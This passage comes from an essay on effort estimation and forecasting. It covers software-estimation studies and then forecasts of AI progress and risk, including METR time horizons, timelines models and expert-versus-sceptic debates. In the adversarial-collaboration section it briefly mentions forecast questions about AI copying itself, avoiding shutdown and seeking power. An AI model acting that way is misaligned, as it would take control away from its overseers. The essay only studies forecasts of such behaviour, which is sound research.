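The team did better with cards on familiar work and worse on unfamiliar work. That makes sense if the cards help draw out what developers know, because they know little about unfamiliar work, but 20 unfamiliar tasks are too few to rely on. The order of the releases is a bigger problem. By the third release, the developers knew the system better than at the start, so they might have estimated familiar tasks more accurately with any method.

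Moløkken-Østvold, Haugen and Benestad (2008), in *Using Planning Poker for Combining Expert Estimates in Software Projects*, avoided this by comparing two sets of tasks from the same period. At a Norwegian company, a small team estimated a random half of its tasks with planning poker. For the other half, the developer who would do the task estimated it alone, as usual. On the planning poker tasks, the agreed figure was less optimistic and more accurate than the average of the first cards, as Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen (2007) had already reported in *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*. However, the developers who estimated alone did about as well as the team, and in both halves the typical task took exactly as long as estimated.

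Discussion beat the average of the same people's figures, but not the estimate of one person who knew the job. The first cards include guesses from colleagues who would not do the work and may know little about that part of the system. The developer who will do the work already has most of the relevant facts, so a company that can ask them may gain little from asking the rest of the team.

The tasks estimated with planning poker also took longer, with a median time twice that of the other tasks, according to Chuniversiteit's *Using planning poker for combining expert estimates in software projects* (2019), a blog summary of the study. Chance may have put harder tasks in that half, and the developers may also have found more work to do because they had discussed the tasks. In slides on the project, *Know when to hold ‘em, know when to fold ‘em*, Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) report that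 code changes for the planning poker tasks removed about twice as many control statements, the branches and loops that make a program hard to follow. The team may have spent the extra hours simplifying its code. If so, the discussion changed the outcome as well as the forecast, which makes the accuracy of the estimates hard to interpret.

Another limit, according to Chuniversiteit's summary, is that the final estimate was rarely far from the average of the first ones, although people were often willing to raise theirs by an hour or to the next card. The first estimates may have been good, or people may have anchored on their own first cards, which simultaneous reveal doesn't prevent because it only hides other people's numbers.

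Planning poker can make beginners' estimates worse. *On using planning poker for estimating user stories* (Mahnič and Hovelja, 2012) compared it with the mean of individual estimates in ten student teams and a group of experts. The teams and experts were estimating user stories, which are short descriptions of a feature that a user wants. The inexperienced developers became more over-optimistic with planning poker, as the polarization experiments would predict. The bias shrank or disappeared as expertise grew.

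Poženel, Fürst and colleagues (2023), in *Agile Effort Estimation*, compared planning poker with two quicker methods, the Bucket System and Affinity Estimation, by having eight teams with a total of 29 students estimate the same 23 user stories. In both quicker methods, team members divide up the stories, silently place each one on a scale from small to large, and then discuss only the placements somebody disputes. Once the students were used to the methods, the three did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the quicker two took about half the time. With only eight teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. Still, a team that discusses everything probably spends much of its time on tasks everyone already agrees on.

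### Four months of argument about AI

The 2022 forecasting tournament, whose forecasts of AI test results were too low, was also meant to change minds through discussion. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts went through four stages. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other directly. In the last, each team read another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts once more. Like planning poker, the process went from independent estimates to explanations to new estimates, but it took months instead of minutes.

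The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. They could not wait until 2100 to check forecasts about that year, so they scored participants on how well they predicted other people's forecasts. This method, reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to learn what the other side thinks, even if they disagree with it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that domain experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's forecasts. At the end, the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain some of the gap. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their risk estimates rose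 to about 1 percent, still only a third of what the experts gave without that assumption.

Karger and colleagues think that participants were mostly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they did not risk being embarrassed by the result. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

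The first of these facts can be read more charitably. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it passes human ability, perhaps suddenly and in the 2040s, would honestly give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimate of other people's worry is harder to explain this way, since participants earned rewards for accuracy.

Some participants blamed the tournament itself. One, who believed the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, wrote that only about a third of their group joined the discussion and that one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is a logical error. These are only two people's memories. A third participant found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, after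 some of the less committed had presumably lost interest.

A superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most had a different complaint. The organisers asked everyone to work on at least 15 of the 59 questions, so the arguments about AI never reached the central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human level. This participant's main success was with someone who doubted that a machine could ever understand cause and effect. After being pointed to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, that person came to think the problem might be solvable. As in discussions among developers, one person supplied a fact the other lacked.

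The organisers had also shown everybody a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk before the first round of discussion, and four of them were 5 percent. Such a list may anchor forecasts, and a planning poker team would have withheld it.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with fewer people and one subject. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

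They forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Some of this small change came from events outside the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

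Lack of effort does not explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well.

The institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. For one of the best, participants forecast whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would affect their views. The concerned group said they would worry less if years went by without one. Their other top cruxes were mostly about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems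 that had been caught seeking power.

The institute then calculated how much each crux would narrow the gap. For the METR question, it estimated that a typical pair whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart would be 21.5 points apart, on average, once the answer was known, a reduction of about 5 percent.

Resolving a crux narrows the gap between two sides' estimates, on average, only if they disagree about how likely a finding is. People who forecast consistently can't expect future evidence to push their estimate in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. So if both sides think the finding is equally likely, the average gap between their estimates is the same afterwards as before.

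Suppose Greta puts the risk at 25 percent and the chance of a dangerous demonstration by 2030 at 50 percent. She would raise her risk estimate to 35 percent if the demonstration happened and lower it to 15 percent if it didn't. Henrik puts the risk at 1 percent and the chance of the demonstration at 10 percent, and he would move to 5.5 percent or 0.5 percent. If the true chance of the demonstration is 30 percent, halfway between their estimates, Greta's risk estimate will end up at 21 percent on average and Henrik's at 2 percent, so the expected gap shrinks from 24 points to 19. If they had both given the demonstration a 30 percent chance and started with the same risk estimates as before, the expected gap would have stayed at 24 points. The demonstration might still have brought them closer and its absence driven them further apart, or the reverse.

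The institute also argued that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less. It invited readers to suggest better cruxes and published a calculator for testing them.

The groups disagreed much less about the risk from AI over the next thousand years than about the risk this century. Over a thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Both groups also expected AI to outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

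Some of the gap might come from the strict definition of catastrophe. One reader, who was about as worried as the concerned group, thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes to expect from AI, since AI systems could take power permanently and leave many people alive. The two groups were still far apart on a milder event the institute had also asked about, the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The concerned group gave it 32 percent and the sceptics 1 percent, which was eight times the sceptics' estimate for existential catastrophe.

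### Shared facts and different starting points

In the software experiments, people disagreed about how much work was needed, and everyone accepted a forgotten activity as a reason to raise the estimate. A programmer who hears that the client also wants the subscriber system connected adds the hours, whether or not they are an optimist. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups disagreed about how to use what they both knew. They had read the same material and could explain each other's case, so neither had many missing facts to supply.

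The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard. The concerned group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out, and was readier to trust arguments with several steps. These choices strongly affect the answer, and no finding from the next few years is likely to show which starting point is better.

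Two such people may not move closer together even if they agree completely about a new piece of evidence. Suppose the sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 percent, which is odds of 1 to 999, and the concerned person puts it at 25 percent, which is odds of 1 to 3. Both learn of a finding that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, so each multiplies their odds by ten. The sceptic moves to 1 percent and the concerned person to 77 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap in percentage points has tripled, and the ratio between their odds is still 333. Their percentages would come close to each other only after a long run of evidence pointing the same way.

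Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what the institute's failure to close the gap implied. One argued that a complicated argument's failure to move careful people with good forecasting records after many hours is a strong sign that it is weak. A participant replied that the institute had picked these sceptics because they were sceptical, that their records came from geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several members of the concerned group had records as good or better. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics thought the result still carried some information, since the sceptics could have started with low estimates and raised them a little after finding holes in their early thinking.

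The participant's objection weakens the argument considerably. Choosing people for their extreme views guarantees a large gap at the start, and may also select for people on both sides who are hard to persuade. The tournament avoided that problem because it did not choose its superforecasters for their views on AI, and they were not persuaded either. But it had the flaws its participants described. Another reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because of its position. Someone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, which takes longer than saying that nothing like it has ever happened.

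The institute also found that, for both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Participants might follow their peers only to fit in, but the institute considers it more likely that they would take the change as a sign of surprising news, which they might not be able to judge for themselves. Delphi's inventors made the experts anonymous partly to keep status out of such judgements. An anonymous summary such as "most participants have raised their estimate" would omit whose estimates had risen, which may be the part people find most informative.

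Recent work on AI risk has used Delphi-style rounds for narrower questions. In the 2025 method for modelling cyber risk, for example, experts estimate parameters such as an attacker's chance of success, then revise them in a second round. These questions are closer to a software task. One specialist may know how criminals choose targets and another how quickly hospitals install security updates, so each can correct the other. The same is true of forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices, where virologists knew the procedures and other forecasters may have known more about how beginners use chatbots.

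Experts in such a panel will often agree more after the second round than before it. That alone does not make them more accurate, since people also converge when they give in to the majority, and for most risk parameters nobody will learn the true value soon. The software researchers could tell whether discussion improved accuracy because they kept everyone's first estimates and later had the actual hours. A panel that forecasts AI can easily store its members' answers from before the discussion and publish their median next to the final one. Anyone can then check whether the discussion helped on the questions that do resolve. On a question such as extinction by 2100, where months of argument moved hardly anyone, the spread of individual answers is more useful to a reader than a single agreed number.

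## Formal models and trend lines against expert judgement

The group methods all end with people agreeing on a number, whereas a formal model calculates it with a formula. People still have to describe the project, but anyone who enters the same description gets the same estimate, even if the client hopes for a lower one. AI forecasters usually use a trend line extended into the future as their formal model.

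### COCOMO

Boehm published COCOMO in 1981, using data on 63 completed projects. The simplest version, Basic COCOMO, needs only the size of the program. For simple projects the formula is:

effort = 2.4 × size^1.05

Effort is in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. A program of 32,000 lines needs 2.4 × 32^1.05 = 91 person-months, or about 13,900 hours at 152 hours per person-month. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, doubling the size a little more than doubles the effort.

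The team has to guess the size, though, because teams seldom know the number of lines until a project is nearly finished (Shepperd 2025, *Estimating software project effort using analogies*). Suppose a team expects 32,000 lines and ends up writing 50,000. The formula gives 146 person-months for the larger size, so the project overruns its estimate by 60 percent even if the formula is exactly right. Anything that lowers the guess, such as an anchor or a forgotten feature, lowers the estimate almost in proportion.

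Size also explains only part of the effort. In a debate with Jørgensen in IEEE Software, Boehm reported that Basic COCOMO came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort for 29 percent of 63 projects. If the errors are lognormal and unbiased, their standard deviation is about 0.7 in natural logarithms, no better than developers' own estimates of small tasks. Intermediate COCOMO, which adjusts the estimate using 15 ratings, such as programmer ability, came that close for 78 percent of the projects, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2. But the projects came from Boehm's own database, and a formula usually fits the data used to build it better than it predicts new projects.

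According to Shepperd, such general models did very poorly in independent tests outside the kind of work they came from. Boehm blamed some of the bad results on how the tests were done. Several researchers had no data for the 15 ratings, so they could only test the basic version of COCOMO. Others counted lines or hours differently from COCOMO's definitions, and in one evaluation Boehm and his colleagues found that this made a threefold difference to the data.

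### Estimating from similar projects

A company can avoid borrowed constants by using its own records. In 1997 Shepperd and Chris Schofield automated the search for similar finished projects, which estimators already did informally. Their program describes each project by features known at the start. It scales each feature from 0 to 1 across the records, then calculates the distance between the new project and each old one. It bases the estimate on the actual effort of the nearest projects, usually two to five.

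Suppose a company's past projects had between 10 and 60 screens and between 0 and 10 links to other systems. A new project will have 20 screens and 4 links.

| Past project | Screens | Links | Distance from new project | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 4 | 0.10 | 900 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 0.14 | 700 |
| C | 40 | 9 | 0.64 | 2,400 |

The two nearest projects average 800 hours. A single unusual project can distort the distances. If the records also included a project with 510 screens, every difference in screens would count a tenth as much, and the program would choose neighbours almost entirely by their links.

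Shepperd and Schofield tested estimation by analogy on 275 projects in nine collections, estimating each project from the others. In all nine, it did at least as well as regression, which fits a formula to the same data. In the two collections where they varied the number of past projects, accuracy began to level off at about ten. A later review covered 20 papers, of which nine favoured analogy, seven favoured regression and four found no clear difference. In another review, analogy did better in 36 comparisons and worse in four. Looking back after 28 years, Shepperd admits that he and Schofield had wanted analogy to do better, which may have influenced their analysis. He also admits that they reported the best results without showing how much the results varied.

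Reference-class forecasting also starts from past cases, but it uses their whole distribution. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the distribution of its outcomes, and places the new project within it, without having to predict what will go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the approach as a remedy for the planning fallacy, and Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for large public projects. Calculating ranges from past errors, as described earlier, applies the same idea to estimation errors. For the company in that example, whose projects typically take 1.22 times their estimates, a project estimated at 1,000 hours needs a budget of about 1,710 hours to be sufficient in 80 percent of cases.

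The forecaster still has to use judgement to choose the reference class. A hospital payroll system could be grouped with other payroll systems, other hospital projects or everything the company has built in the last three years, and each class may lead to a different budget. A few IT projects overrun enormously, and a small class may not include any of them.

### Sixteen comparisons

In many fields, formulas predict better than experts do. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in 1954 and found that statistical rules usually beat clinicians. Software estimation looks like an exception. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed 16 studies that compared experts' estimates with those of formal models. The average expert was more accurate than the average model in ten studies and less accurate in six.

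The overall difference between experts and models was small. In the 12 studies with comparable measures of error, weighted by their number of observations, the average error was 99 percent for experts and 107 percent for models. When Jørgensen left out one laboratory study with extremely inaccurate estimates, both averages fell to 78 percent. The six field studies split evenly between experts and models, and none found a large difference.

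Individual experts and models differed from one another much more than the averages did. In the laboratory study that Jørgensen left out, five experienced professionals estimated ten projects, and the researchers applied two formulas to the same projects. Everyone received the final size of each system. The best professional had an average error of 32 percent and the worst 1,107 percent. Of the formulas, COCOMO had an average error of 758 percent and the other 107 percent, which was better than three of the five professionals.

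Experts tended to be more accurate than models that had not been adapted to the company using them. The experts were more accurate in four of six studies and the model in one, with mixed results in the sixth. Models built from an organisation's own data, or from similar organisations' data, did better. They were more accurate than the experts in four studies and less accurate in two, with mixed results in three.

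Experts also seemed to do better when they knew something that the model's inputs left out. Psychologists call such information a broken-leg cue. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can predict better. In the debate, Jørgensen gave the example of a serious conflict between a project leader and the best programmer. Experts' average error was 36 percent in studies where they had extra information and 157 percent in studies where they had only the model's inputs. This evidence is indirect, because the two groups of studies may have differed in difficulty. Even with the same information as the models, experts were more accurate in three of four studies.

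In four of the 16 studies, researchers also combined the two approaches, and the combined estimates were about as accurate as the best single method. In one of them, the simple average of an expert's estimate, a regression and an analogy was more accurate than any of the three, because the methods tended to make large errors on different projects. In another, 14 project leaders estimated a project that had taken eight person-months. Their own estimates averaged 28.4 person-months, and the estimates from two commercial models averaged 27.7 and 48.5. After seeing the models' results, the leaders gave final estimates that averaged 27.7, still about three and a half times the actual effort.

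### Boehm's defence of models

Boehm did not consider ten studies out of 16 conclusive. He argued that the people in experiments may not be typical of those who estimate in companies. Researchers also often use finished projects, whereas companies need estimates at the beginning, when they can be wrong by a factor of two to four. Most companies relied on judgement, and their results were poor. In one analysis, only four of 50 completed projects came within 10 percent of their estimates. Boehm also cited a Standish figure that only about 30 percent of projects met their estimates, but Standish's samples have the problems described earlier.

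His stronger argument was about pressure to lower estimates. A manager who wants a lower figure from COCOMO has to enter a smaller size or a better team rating, and the change is recorded. An expert can lower an estimate without giving a reason. Jørgensen replied that the size and the ratings are themselves judgements, and that he had repeatedly seen projects use a model to disguise an expert's estimate. A recorded change is easier to challenge than a private one, but only if somebody checks the inputs.

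Boehm and his colleagues had also asked 44 acquisition managers and cost specialists when models were more useful than judgement. The respondents favoured models for preparing and evaluating cost proposals, and judgement for deciding whether to build software or buy it. These were opinions, and Jørgensen knew of no evidence that models helped with the risk analyses Boehm recommended. Jørgensen and Boehm agreed that companies should learn from the difference between estimated and actual effort. Boehm had once hoped that such feedback would make models ever more accurate, but by the time of the debate he thought the software industry changed too fast for that.

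### Machine learning and language models

Machine learning has not clearly settled the question. Jørgensen argued in the debate that simple models usually do as well as complicated ones, which can overfit old data. Later research on Deep-SE, a neural network that estimates small tasks from their written descriptions, supports him. Its developers reported that it beat simpler methods, but when Vali Tawosi, Rebecca Moussa and Federica Sarro repeated the tests, it was significantly better than guessing the median in only a few cases.

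Language models could remove one of the experts' main advantages, because they can read a full specification and the notes from client meetings, which Jørgensen thought impractical to turn into inputs for a formula. But they don't use an explicit formula, and older ones were sensitive to the wording of the question, as people are. A company can test a newer model on its own finished projects before relying on it, as long as the model has not seen the actual hours.

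### Extending a trend line

Forecasters often apply a formal model to METR's time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50 percent time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest at the time of her forecast was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that pace the longest would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

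Her adjustment amounts to choosing a doubling time. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability sped up around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. A forecaster can therefore fit the line to all the data since 2019 or only to the faster recent years. The long-run trend that METR considers most reliable is one doubling every six to seven months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The next table starts from five hours in late November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, and applies each doubling time for 13 months.

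| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's long-run trend | 18 hours |
| 5.7 months | Implied by Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate in April | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's estimate in November | 61 hours |

Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66. In March Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. By 20 November, METR's longest horizon for a public model had reached 27 hours. If it continues to double every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December, which is within Cotra's January range and about a third of the 100 hours in her March guess. The long-run trend's forecast of 18 hours would then be too low by a factor of 1.9, and her median of 24 hours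 by a factor of 1.5.

This comparison is uncertain because METR changed its set of tasks twice. Cotra made her forecast two weeks before METR replaced the original set with a larger one. METR (2026) reported that the change raised the estimates for Opus 4.5 by 11 percent and GPT-5 by 55 percent, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. This made the trend steeper although the models were the same. METR also corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the second set, so measurements with that set could hardly have shown whether 24 hours was right.

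The November figure comes from a third set of tasks, which would take people far longer. If this change of tasks shifted the longest horizon as much as the January change shifted GPT-5's, 27 hours could correspond to anything from 17 to 42 hours on the earlier scale, which is nearly Cotra's whole range. The new tasks may give lower readings, since a horizon of five hours in November 2025, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 50 hours a year later. Forecasters can avoid some of this uncertainty by naming the task set in the question and stating how the question will be resolved if METR replaces that set.

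Trend lines have still done well compared with people. In the 2022 tournament, the participants' median did not beat a rule that continued the current trend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. But Todd's own extrapolations of the trend to the end of 2026 were also too low. A line fitted to old data will be too low if growth speeds up.

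A straight line on a logarithmic scale also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so past doublings don't show exactly how hard the next ones will be.

### Models with more parts

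Some forecasters build structural models to predict when AI will reach a milestone that no test measures, such as replacing a company's programmers. These models calculate the date from separate assumptions about the factors that determine it. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy was an influential early example. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy, using the human brain and evolution as guides. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computing power, given falling prices, better algorithms and growing budgets.

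The anchors differed by a factor of about 10^17. The brain performs very roughly 10^24 calculations between birth and adulthood, while all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed something like 10^41. Suppose the computing power that a developer can effectively afford grows tenfold every three years. Replacing the lower anchor with the higher one then delays the forecast date by 51 years. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

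The AI Futures Project's newer model, published at the end of 2025, predicts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons until they were long enough for that job. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling takes more or less time than the one before. In a January 2026 note, a co-author of METR's original paper wrote that changing this parameter alone can move the date between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on it.

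In a simplified calculation, the 80 percent time horizon is 1.5 hours in April 2026 and the next doubling takes four months. A year of work, about 2,000 hours, is then 10.4 doublings away, and three years of work is 12 doublings away.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon reaches one year of work | Horizon reaches three years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | mid-2028 | autumn 2028 |
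| the same time | autumn 2029 | spring 2030 |
| 10% more time than the last | late 2031 | spring 2033 |

In the first row, the doubling times (4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on) never add up to more than 40 months. The horizon would therefore pass any length by August 2029, so the length an Automated Coder needs hardly affects the answer. In the last row, the required length changes the answer by a year and a half.

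The forecasters had to choose the required time horizon themselves. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together with his shorter doubling time, new measurements and METR's new set of tasks, this moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set this part of the model, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

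The model then underpredicted how much AI would speed up progress. In the autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

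The surprise also depends on METR's judgement. No overall figure from 1.3 to 3 would have surprised METR. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, that range implies an AI speedup of 1.2 to 2.4, and 1.2 would have been much less surprising under the model.

Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's simulated futures that matched a speedup of 1.7, and got a median of February 2027 for AI that can replace human researchers. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. After comparing these results, the forecasters concluded that such AI would probably arrive in 2027.

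### When the line should win

A trend line should usually outweigh expert opinion if researchers have measured the same quantity in the same way for years, the forecast is short-term, and the experts know of nothing that would change the pace. The slope of METR's trend is a better guide than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every reanalysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Anyone who predicts a sharp slowdown next year should be able to name a cause.

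Specific information is a good reason to depart from the trend line. A researcher who knows that a laboratory has a much stronger unreleased model is in the same position as the person who knows about the broken leg.

The trend line is also weaker evidence about things it doesn't measure. Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with work inside OpenAI and Google shows how large the gap between the two can be. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* is another example. According to Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), the scenario's technical forecasts held up, but most of its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture did not.

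Averaging a trend line with an expert panel's forecast helps more when their errors are less correlated. If both are unbiased and have log errors of 0.5, the average has an error of about 0.35 when the errors are independent, but 0.47 when their correlation is 0.8. Cotra's January forecast started from the trend, so averaging it with the trend would mostly count the same evidence twice. A panel should therefore make its own forecast before seeing the trend line.

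Averaging helps most when one forecast is too high and the other too low. If the outcome is 35 hours, a trend forecast of 18 hours and an expert forecast of 60 have a geometric mean of 33, which is closer than either. If the expert instead forecasts 24 hours, the mean is 21, which is worse than the expert's forecast alone. Expert and trend forecasts of AI test results have both often been too low, so correcting for past errors might help more than averaging.

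Such a correction can also go wrong. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project used one to push back the date by which its AI 2027 scenario had predicted AI would take over research. In July a preliminary update raised the measured pace of progress from 65 to about 75 percent of the scenario's pace, and by November the group was forecasting 2027 again.

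## Effort estimates inside measurements of AI progress

METR's time horizons depend partly on effort estimates, though forecasters who extend its trend line usually treat them as measurements. A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task, so METR has to know how long each task takes a skilled person. For most of the longest tasks, nobody had measured this time, so it was estimated.

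### How METR computes a time horizon

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each comes with instructions and a program that checks the result.

To find out how long the tasks take, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions as the models and work as fast as they can. METR typically collects about four attempts per task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. According to METR, using ordinary averages would raise the lengths by about 25 percent. The professionals don't know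 the code beforehand, so someone who works with it every day would probably be faster.

Each model then attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for a success rate of 80 percent gives:

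80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h was 12 hours and β was about 0.6, which gives an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. The same curve predicts success rates of 98 percent on one-minute tasks, 66 percent on four-hour tasks and 37 percent on 30-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, though models usually finish them several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average over such tasks, and its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent,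 with the success rates on the curve. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

### Lengths that nobody measured

METR has no reliable human baseline for 29 percent of the tasks, or about 66. Sometimes nobody tried the task, and sometimes nobody who tried it succeeded. A researcher then estimates how long the task would take a person, sometimes after asking an expert.

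In January, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured times fell from six to five. The other 26, or 84 percent, have estimated lengths, compared with about a fifth of the shorter tasks. If those 26 take 15 hours on average, measuring them with four attempts each would require 1,560 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts would fail.

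In March 2026 METR checked the estimates on tasks that also had measured times. The estimates had come first, so the measured times couldn't have anchored them. About 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and 80 percent of individual human baselines were within a factor of about three. The standard deviation of the error, in natural logarithms, was 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for single baselines.

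About 68 percent of the developers' estimates of short tasks described earlier fell within a factor of two, but with an error of 1.05, only about half of these estimates would. However, METR's researchers are estimating how long a stranger will need, and with a spread of 0.78, two skilled people typically differ by a factor of about two on the same task. Even a single measured time is more reliable than an estimate, and averaging four people's times halves the error from 0.78 to 0.39.

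The error on long tasks may be larger than 1.05, because METR could calculate it only from tasks that somebody had finished, and few of those were long. The figure for an unmeasured task also depends on whether the researcher estimates the most likely time or the median. If people's times are lognormal with a spread of 0.78, the most likely time is 46 percent below the median, which is what the geometric mean of several people's times approximates.

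### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded

Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest ones are probably too high because of regression to the mean. Suppose true task lengths are lognormal with a median of one hour and a logarithmic spread of 2, so about two thirds of tasks take between 8 minutes and 7.4 hours. A researcher estimates one task at 20 hours, with a typical error of 1.05.

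The estimates vary more than the true lengths because they also contain errors. Their variance is 2² + 1.05² = 5.1, of which 4, or 78 percent, comes from real differences between tasks. The estimate of 20 hours is 3.0 above the middle on the log scale, so the true length is probably about 0.78 × 3.0 = 2.35 above it, which is 10.5 hours. This is because overestimated 10-hour tasks are more common than underestimated 40-hour tasks. The next table gives the likely length of a task recorded at 20 hours, depending on where the figure came from.

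| Source of the 20-hour figure | Likely true length | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's estimate | 10.5 hours | 2.3 to 48 hours |
| One person's measured time | 13.5 hours | 4.1 to 45 hours |
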